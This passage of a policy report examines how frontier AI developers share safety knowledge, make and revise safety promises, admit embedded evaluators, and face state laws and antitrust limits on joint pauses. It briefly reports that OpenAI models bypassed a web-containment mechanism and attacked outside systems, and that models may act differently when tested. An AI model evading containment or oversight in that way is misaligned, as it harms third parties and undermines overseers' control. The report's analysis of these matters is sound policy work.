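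Shared work can have a practical benefit even where it creates no trust, because it makes researchers at different companies agree on terms, tests and what counts as an incident. If the companies later want to make promises to one another, they will be able to specify what would break them.

### The companies outside

The developers that most need safety knowledge are the least likely to have it, but existing arrangements connect companies that already employ large safety teams. The Forum's six members do not include any Chinese developer or xAI, although Elon Musk supported the call for a slowdown in September 2026. Baidu, the Partnership on AI's first Chinese member, left in 2020. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers, which could help, but a company accused of copying its members' models is unlikely to be among the first to receive it.

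The planned standards authority may exclude even some of the Forum's members. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in its first round of assessments, according to 李, though its standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some feared that the rules would keep competitors out of the market, particularly developers of open models who had no part in writing them. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but asked who writes them and "whose interests the rules are protecting".

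Gomez has his own interests as a competitor of these companies, but his question is fair. A $5 million test is a small expense for Google but could be prohibitive for a start-up, even if nobody intended that. Yet exempting every small or open developer would leave a gap that grows as those developers catch up. Giving outsiders a vote on the standards and helping smaller companies pay for the tests would address part of the complaint without lowering the standards.

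Governments and the public are also left out when companies share safety knowledge only with each other. In June 2026, Meserole told Congress that AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks had grown predictably, and that policymakers who were surprised should treat that as a "wake-up call". He wanted stronger channels of communication between companies and government. The nuclear industry offers one precedent. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) see confidential reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold such reports from the public. The NRC learned more than it could have discovered alone, but citizens had to trust both organisations to act on the information.

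## Public safety promises and how rivals can check them

Public promises are more relevant than shared warnings to whether a developer would delay its next model. Since 2018, frontier developers have promised to stop competing in some circumstances, to withhold models that are too dangerous and to let outsiders inspect their work. How much a promise reassures a rival depends on its conditions and on whether the rival could tell if the developer broke it.

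### Three kinds of promise

Alder could make an unconditional promise to test its next model whatever Birch does. It could make a conditional promise, to test if it has good evidence that Birch is testing too. Or it could make a voidable promise, to test unless it has good evidence that Birch is skipping the tests. If Alder can't tell what Birch is doing, it must still test under a voidable promise but not under a conditional one.

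In the prisoner's dilemma between Alder and Birch, each team gets 10 if both test and 4 if both skip. A team that skips alone gets 12 and leaves the other with 0. If Birch believes an unconditional promise from Alder to test, Birch does best by skipping. In the assurance game, skipping alone earns only 8, so Birch would test if it believed the same promise.

With the other promises, Birch's best choice depends on d, the chance that Alder finds out what Birch is doing before it releases its own model. Suppose Alder skips the tests whenever its promise allows. Under a voidable promise, Birch earns 10 by testing. If it skips, it earns 4 when Alder finds out and 12 when Alder doesn't, or 12 − 8d on average. Testing is at least as good when

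d ≥ 1/4.

Under a conditional promise, Birch gains from testing only if Alder sees it do so. It earns 10d on average by testing and 4 by skipping, so testing is at least as good when

d ≥ 2/5.

If Alder has a 30% chance of finding out that Birch cheated, a voidable promise keeps Birch careful and a conditional one doesn't. But a voidable promise leaves Alder with nothing whenever Birch cheats undetected, and one false alarm would release Alder from the promise. Conditional promises can also fail if both teams make them, because each may wait for the other to start.

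### What companies promised before 2026

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A leading rival that believed this promise would have less reason to rush, since OpenAI would help it instead of trying to overtake it. But OpenAI kept the right to judge which rivals deserved help. In Jacob Coxon's account, people at Anthropic still felt locked in a race in 2026, so the clause evidently hadn't reassured them.

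In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models before release with outside help, protecting model weights from theft and publishing what the models could and couldn't do. They applied regardless of what rivals did, but they didn't specify any test result that would require a company to hold a model back.

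Sixteen companies, including xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish, by February 2025, a safety framework with its rules for testing models and responding to danger. Each would define a level of risk it considered intolerable and "not develop or deploy" a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The promise applied even if a company's rivals were careless. However, each company set its own thresholds and could revise them. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and published a full version in August 2025.

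In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying it may relax its own safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Critics thought the clause invited a race to the bottom, since one careless release could loosen everyone's standards. But OpenAI's safeguards stay in place until it has evidence that a rival has released such a system, and the public announcement would let other developers see what had changed.

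### When Anthropic would pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the best-known promise to pause training. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. From October 2024, a footnote let Anthropic avoid a pause by lowering its required safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection, although many people had taken the promise as unconditional.

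Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the general commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include keeping its existing protections against the misuse of models for biological and chemical weapons, and publishing regular reports on its models' risks. It says it "cannot commit" to following the stricter industry-wide recommendations alone.

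The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has an appendix setting out when the company would still delay. It covers "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that seem to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
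| Strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close behind and less careful | No commitment to delay |

In the last case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic had already clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but a rival can't rely on Anthropic to do so.

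The promise to match careful competitors applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about all of them, and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Google therefore has some reason to make its precautions visible, since that could help bind Anthropic to the promise, but one secretive competitor may be enough to free Anthropic from it. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because others are creating the danger anyway, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must also approve the report.

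Anthropic's reason for the change is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, it argues, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". According to Semafor, an executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thought it had been a mistake to make such specific commitments.

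Mowshowitz treats the change mainly as a matter of trust, asking how far Anthropic had broken its promises. Gan's model partly supports Anthropic's argument, since restraint by one company achieves little in the model. But other developers can learn from the episode that a company may withdraw a burdensome promise before having to keep it, so Anthropic's next promise will reassure them less, even if it is sincere.

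Companies can also change how they define their thresholds, and a rival would find it hard to tell whether a change was an honest correction or made for convenience. In July 2026, Anthropic specified that its threshold for automated research would not be met if AI tools were dramatically speeding up its work but overall progress stayed constant or slowed. It said it wanted to capture the onset of runaway self-improvement, which it had found hard to define. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, but wants a much higher bar for doing so when a threshold is about to matter.

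### How outsiders have scored the promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that had made the 2023 commitments. They turned each commitment into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

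A company that scored zero for protecting its weights may still have good defences and keep them private because the details could help thieves. Wang and colleagues could score only what companies disclosed, and they concluded that companies making public commitments should also publish evidence that others can verify.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies' practices more broadly. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight developers in six areas, using evidence the institute had collected from public documents and a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, received a D or D−. Several overall grades had risen since July, but no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from very powerful AI. A company with a poor grade can dismiss it as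 campaigning, because the grades depend on the panel's judgement and the institute also organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which leaves less room for opinion. The average score rose from 37 in the first edition, in 2023, but had fallen almost back to that level by 2025. That year, xAI and the image generator Midjourney each scored 14. IBM scored highest, at 95, but it is not among the leaders in the AI race, so its rivals have little need to watch it.

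All three scorecards can embarrass a company that publishes little, and their criteria show other companies what better disclosure would look like. The scorecards are much less useful for catching a breach, because graders rely heavily on what companies say about themselves and publish results once or twice a year at most. If Alder skipped its tests in January and said nothing, Birch might see only a slightly lower transparency score for Alder in December.

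### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a short agreement at the White House. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems
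- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They said laws might follow, but committed themselves whether or not they do. The accord creates no new legal requirements, penalties or enforcer. Donald Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

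Several of the measures were already in place, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, but they didn't always work. One of the OpenAI models behind the July security incident had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks presented the accord as the companies "accepting responsibility", while Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

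The board committee could be the most useful layer. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began attacking outside systems. If the report is right, a committee that received such warnings directly might have stepped in. But the committee would be part of OpenAI, and the accord doesn't give Google or Anthropic the right to see what OpenAI's auditor finds. The promise of good controls is also so vague that a rival would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken it.

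The administration had already arranged a separate review of new models. PPC Land reports that on 2 June 2026, 17 months after revoking Joe Biden's mandatory rules, Trump ordered officials to set it up. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, leading companies agreed in August that they could give the government certain models for up to 30 days before release. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, which appeared to leave out open-weight models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, objected that a rulebook known only to the companies "doesn't work". Officials might learn from the reviews that a company had skimped on safety, but companies outside the agreement wouldn't know the rules.

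### Evaluators inside the companies

For most of the industry's history, outside evaluators tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst dangers may come from models that a company uses internally long before it sells them, and the risk depends heavily on how its staff monitor those models and respond to warnings. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, adds that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

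In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He committed Anthropic to this at once, whatever its rivals did, and called it the key to verifying any later promise about pace. He cited as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Unlike those supervisors, who have a regulator's authority behind them, the evaluators would depend on the company's invitation.

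Anthropic's unconditional promise drew a similar pledge from Sam Altman for OpenAI the same day, which is what Amodei means by a "race to the top". The promise probably worked because giving evaluators access is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

Anthropic had begun to carry out its promise by mid-October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators moved into Anthropic and that the company can't veto their conclusions.

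Their first results came out on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair reason, because the details rivals would need to check Anthropic's conduct could also help them catch up. METR had the right to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, which partly remedies the problem because readers at least know which conclusions they must take on trust.

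METR also corrected the impression left by one of Anthropic's reports. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two and that the company thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

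METR's record is some evidence against the sceptics who doubt its independence from Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) publicly judged that a section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. However, METR still has to trust that a company shows it everything relevant.

OpenAI took until 16 November to announce its first agreements, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The agreements differ in length and scope.

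- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.
- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) considers it essential that they may publicly explain the limits on their work.
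- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on each request for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but OpenAI's safety committee will receive the full findings. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

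Apollo Research's team can talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. It can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. "They tell you what you’re missing," she said of employees. The October firings may also have made staff wary of speaking.

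OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet existed for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators and thinks the program plausibly satisfies the White House Accord, but not Altman's September promise. By early December, then, Anthropic had substantially done what it promised, while OpenAI had started a narrower program. The accord commits Google, Meta and xAI to an outside auditor or evaluator, but not to employee-like access.

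### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 can turn some voluntary promises into legal duties. Developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make an important change to the framework, they must publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, including for misleading statements about whether they have followed the framework.

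A company can still write a modest framework to comply with the law and put its more ambitious promises in other documents. Anthropic notes in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses SB 53 in separate documents. Breaking its promise to match careful competitors would not necessarily violate its legal framework.

California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. About every three months, large developers must send the office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries could cover the hidden progress that rivals most want to know about, but they are confidential, and the information the state publishes each year will cover only incidents, in anonymised form.

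New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers of similar size. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), these developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Officials there will hear of an accident much sooner than those in California. But neither state's deadline applies when a developer skips three months of voluntary tests, because that isn't an incident.

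The Illinois law adds an independent check. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the law, SB 315, is the first state law to require annual outside audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could discover that a company had skipped tests even if no accident followed, and the company couldn't end the audits when they became inconvenient. But an annual audit is slow in a field where developers release several models a year.

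These duties may spread beyond the three states. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed what Khan (2026) calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into a national framework. Every large American developer would then have to meet the same minimum requirements, and each would depend a little less on the others' goodwill.

### Whether a rival would know in time

Most of these arrangements are too slow or inform the wrong people, so they don't give rivals the early warning that restraint depends on in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

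| Check | What it could reveal | Who learns it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks under California law | A weakened promise | Everyone, within 30 days |
| Scorecards | Missing disclosures | Everyone, once or twice a year |
| Audits under the White House Accord | Controls that don't work | The company's own board |
| State incident reports | Serious incidents | State officials, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |
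| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Risks from released models and some internal ones | Everyone, every three to six months |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Conduct inside the company | METR first, then everyone once it publishes |

Anthropic's reports can describe its models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic began using a new model internally just after the date a report describes, up to seven months could pass before the next report covered it. Anthropic promises a separate analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model is significantly more dangerous than those it has already described, but it makes that judgment itself. METR's view that the models of 15 July might have crossed a warning threshold appeared 16 weeks after that date. If Alder had decided on 15 July to skip three months of tests and Birch had learned of it 16 weeks later, Alder would already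 have released its model.

A promise to publish something by a fixed date is much easier for rivals to check than a promise to be careful, because they can quickly spot a missing document. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, outsiders noticed within weeks, and 60 British politicians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it had kept them. A company can also publish a report on time and still have done the tests badly.

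Embedded evaluators come closest to providing timely evidence, because they can see a breach as it happens. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If both companies allowed it, METR could tell each within days whether the other had kept a specific promise. In the calculation for Alder and Birch, even a 25% chance of such a warning was enough to make a voidable promise work.

The present terms don't provide for this. Transluce can't publish findings about OpenAI's internal models, which rivals can't observe for themselves, and METR's reports on Anthropic take months to reach readers. The promises also need to be more exact. An evaluator could hardly certify that a company had "strongly considered" a pause, but it could confirm that the company had finished a named set of tests before starting a larger training run.

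## What competition law allows rivals to agree on

If METR told Anthropic and OpenAI whether each had finished its promised tests before training a larger model, each could wait without worrying that the other had skipped its tests and gone ahead. But a lawyer might see two leading rivals jointly delaying their products while a third party checks that neither cheats, which is roughly how a cartel works. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) forbids many agreements of this kind, and good intentions are often no defence.

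### Why a joint delay can be illegal

If two cement makers agree to produce less, cement becomes scarce and both can charge more. An agreement between Alder and Birch to release their models later has a similar effect on customers, who must pay for a worse product while they wait for a better one.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, prohibits any contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Breaking Section 1 requires an agreement, though not a written one, so a developer may delay its own model for as long as it likes, even if it hopes a rival will follow.

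Felstead's 2025 paper on collaboration between frontier developers explains that courts judge agreements between competitors by one of two standards. They usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output as illegal per se, meaning illegal regardless of their benefits. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which compares the harm to competition with the benefits.

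Public safety is hard to count among those benefits. In the 1970s, an association of American engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The engineers' argument closely resembles the case for avoiding an AI race. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks courts are unlikely to accept that competition is too dangerous for a particular industry. Felstead adds that they might be more lenient with frontier AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product.

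The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private customers can all sue. Customers who win receive three times their losses. If a joint delay cost each of 10 million subscribers $10, the companies would owe $300 million.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include limits on production and on technical development. Unlike the American per se rule, it lets companies defend any agreement by proving four things:

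- it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress
- consumers receive a fair share of the benefit
- the restrictions are indispensable
- the companies still face competition.

Article 101 also covers "concerted practices", in which rivals coordinate informally, for example by telling each other their plans. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks Article 101 up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

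One case shows why regulators distrust technical cooperation. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for an agreement with Daimler, which avoided a fine by reporting it. Engineers from the three companies had met regularly to discuss a system for cleaning diesel exhaust. The companies could have cleaned it better than the law required, but agreed not to compete by doing so.

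### Three agreements between Alder and Birch

Suppose Alder and Birch agree to send each other reports of dangerous behaviour by their models, such as an attempt to escape from a test environment. Neither company limits what it sells, and both can fix faults sooner. An American court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason and would probably approve the agreement. The main danger is that a report about "the model we plan to release in March" also reveals a launch date. If Birch replies with its own date, the two could slow down together without discussing it. They can reduce this risk by removing dates, prices and customers' names from the reports and sending them through an intermediary. These precautions matter at least as much in Europe, where exchanging future plans can itself be illegal.

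Suppose instead that Alder and Birch adopt a common safety test. The rule of reason would normally apply too, and customers gain because they can compare the two models. But companies can use safety standards to exclude competitors. In 1980, American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited about 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against allowing plastic pipes. They won 394 to 390, and the Supreme Court later ruled that antitrust law applied to what they had done. Alder and Birch would therefore be wise to let other developers help write the test, and to leave each company free to decide what to do with a model that fails. If they promised each other not to release such a model, they would be agreeing to limit output. They must also avoid the German carmakers' mistake of agreeing not to exceed the standard.

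A promise to delay all releases for three months is much riskier. A court could well treat it as a limit on output and condemn it per se. Alder's lawyers might point to a 1984 case about televised college football, in which the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because teams can't play without agreeing on rules. They could argue that customers won't buy AI unless developers cooperate on safety, or that judges have too little experience of such agreements to condemn them outright. However, the colleges lost even under the rule of reason.

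In Europe, the delay would probably count as a restriction by object. It would also be hard to call indispensable, because it would hold back harmless models along with dangerous ones. An agreement to delay only models that failed a specific test, and only until someone fixed them, would have a better chance of being allowed.

Of the three agreements, sharing reports carries the least legal risk but also does the least to stop a race, because each company still decides alone what to build and when to sell it.

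### Four ways to arrange a pause

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop work on it and tell other developers. Those developers would then stop work on similar models until someone had investigated the danger and put precautions in place. Felstead examines four versions of this plan.

| Version | How it works | Risk under Section 1 |
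|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Companies sign a contract to test, notify one another and pause | High, probably illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each company signs separately with the same auditor, which tells all of them when to pause | Uncertain |
| Legal requirement | Government orders the pause | None |

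The mutual auditor resembles the arrangement with METR. Separate contracts and objective tests would help the companies argue that the rule of reason applies. But one company's failed test would stop another company's work, so a court might treat the separate contracts as a single agreement.

According to Felstead, the features that would make a pause effective, including commitment, verification and consequences for cheating, would also prove that an agreement existed. Companies that want to reassure their rivals therefore have to create evidence against themselves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of an AI race, firms can sustain restraint just by watching and responding to each other. American courts generally don't treat that alone as a conspiracy, so this kind of restraint might be lawful. Real companies would find it much harder to sustain without discussing what counts as a breach.

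OpenAI's charter shows how small the difference can be between a company's own decision and an agreement with a rival. OpenAI could decide alone to keep its promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI. But it also promises to "start assisting" the rival, and the rival would presumably have to agree to that. Felstead thinks the arrangement could then become an illegal agreement to limit output.

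Other kinds of cooperation could be illegal even if they paid for safety work. Alder and Birch would risk breaking the law if they agreed on a minimum price to fund their testing, or agreed that one would sell to businesses and the other to consumers. But Felstead expects most joint testing, incident sharing and joint building of models for safety research to survive a legal challenge. He worries that companies may avoid even lawful cooperation because they can't be sure of winning in court.

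### Ways to get permission

| Route | What companies gain | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance from regulators | A general account of what federal officials would challenge | States and customers can still sue, and a new administration can change it |
| Advance review | The Justice Department's or FTC's view of one specific plan | It can take months, and officials may decline to answer |
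| Registered research venture or standards body | The rule of reason, and no tripling of damages | It doesn't cover agreements to limit output |
| Statutory exemption | A defence against private and state lawsuits as well as federal ones | Companies must stay within its terms |
| Government rule | No agreement between rivals is needed | Government must decide to impose it |

The FTC and the Justice Department had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors from 2000 until December 2024, when the agencies withdrew them without a replacement. The guidelines would have been of limited use to frontier developers, because their "safety zones" covered only companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, or joint research that at least three independent efforts could match. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that Andrew Ferguson, who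 now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. By July 2026, the two agencies were working on an update, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, was among the groups that asked them to include AI safety.

In an advance review, the Justice Department can reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to state its position. A favourable reply describes only the department's present intention. Felstead suspects that frontier developers hadn't asked for a review because they feared the department would decline to state its position, which would leave them uncertain and might attract an investigation.

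The research and standards route relies on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Felstead proposes amending it to allow joint pauses that have a specific safety trigger and a time limit, and that officials can review. He also favours new guidelines with a safe harbour for safety research, and an exemption like the one Congress created for cybersecurity in 2015.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) describes how that exemption came about. In April 2014, regulators announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Companies remained uncertain, partly because the statement didn't bind private plaintiffs. Congress passed the exemption 20 months later. The law made companies surer of what was allowed, though it may not have made much more conduct legal.

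In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a similar bill for AI, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. Besides letting companies share information, it would let them agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI to reduce certain dangers, such as weapons, theft by hostile states and loss of human control. They would have to notify the Justice Department first but would not need its approval. A company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that other purposes played no more than an "insubstantial" part.

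That may be hard to prove for a delay. If Alder is behind schedule, a joint pause makes Alder safer and also stops Birch from winning Alder's customers. Alder's managers will probably have discussed both benefits, and a court could read their emails. The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop a delay that is likely to increase the overall danger, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

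The bill has two weaknesses as a safeguard against collusion. It explicitly excludes price-fixing, market division and boycotts in the section on sharing information, but not in the one on joint delays. The notices would also be secret, so smaller developers and customers might not know that the leading companies had agreed to a delay. Publishing a summary of each agreement, without the dangerous details, would help the public trust it.

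A binding rule avoids most of these problems, because a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with its competitors. Competitors may also lobby together for such a rule. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940, in a case against oil companies, that informal encouragement from officials does not give the same protection. Donald Trump's support for the White House Accord would therefore not excuse its signatories if they used their meetings to agree on a slower pace.

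### The waiver request and the lawsuit

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei asked developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" and wanted the government to host the talks or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed federal safety requirements but didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work.

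Whether rival developers need an antitrust waiver probably depends on the kind of cooperation. OpenAI could admit outside evaluators or help draft safety standards without one. It would take a much greater legal risk by agreeing with Anthropic on how fast to train new models.

People with very different politics resisted the request. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson, speaking for himself, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution'* (2026) reports that Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Joe Biden, wanted Congress to regulate AI and called self-regulation by large technology companies a "proven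 failure".

But the idea had some support in Congress. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill at one stage of the negotiations (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

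On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions. As evidence, the plaintiffs cite the public replies that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis gave to Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, and *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter that many of the companies' employees signed in July.

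The subscribers object to what they call "collective restraint" when companies arrange it in private, but not to a company slowing down alone or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that leaving AI safety to self-serving agreements among companies could itself end in disaster.

The case was filed as a proposed class action, so a judge would have to approve the class before the four plaintiffs could represent other subscribers. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the companies reached an agreement. Four executives publicly supporting the same idea is weak evidence of an agreement, especially since none of them is known to have promised a particular speed. Private talks could be stronger evidence, but as far as anyone has reported, those between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were about standards, not a slower pace.

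Even if the subscribers lose, the lawsuit could discourage the public statements that build a norm of restraint. A lawyer who reads the complaint may advise employees not to sign another letter like *Pacing the Frontier*, or executives not to endorse one.

### What antitrust experts thought

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities needs special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. It doesn't name the experts or give their number, so it is a better guide to the arguments than to how widely each view is held.

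Some experts thought courts could already tell honest safety work from collusion. One of them warned of a "long history" of industries using safety to justify standards that harm competition. Another believed developers had shown they couldn't be relied on to protect the public, and wanted regulation before release instead. A third, citing the engineers' case, objected to letting officials excuse an agreement's harm to competition because of its other benefits, since companies could then ask them to consider any fashionable social goal. This expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, because officials can withdraw outdated guidance.

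These answers are more convincing for shared tests and incident reports than for a joint pause. The rule of reason can protect a pause only if a court agrees to apply it, and guidance from federal officials wouldn't stop a lawsuit like the subscribers'.

### Whether the law is a real obstacle

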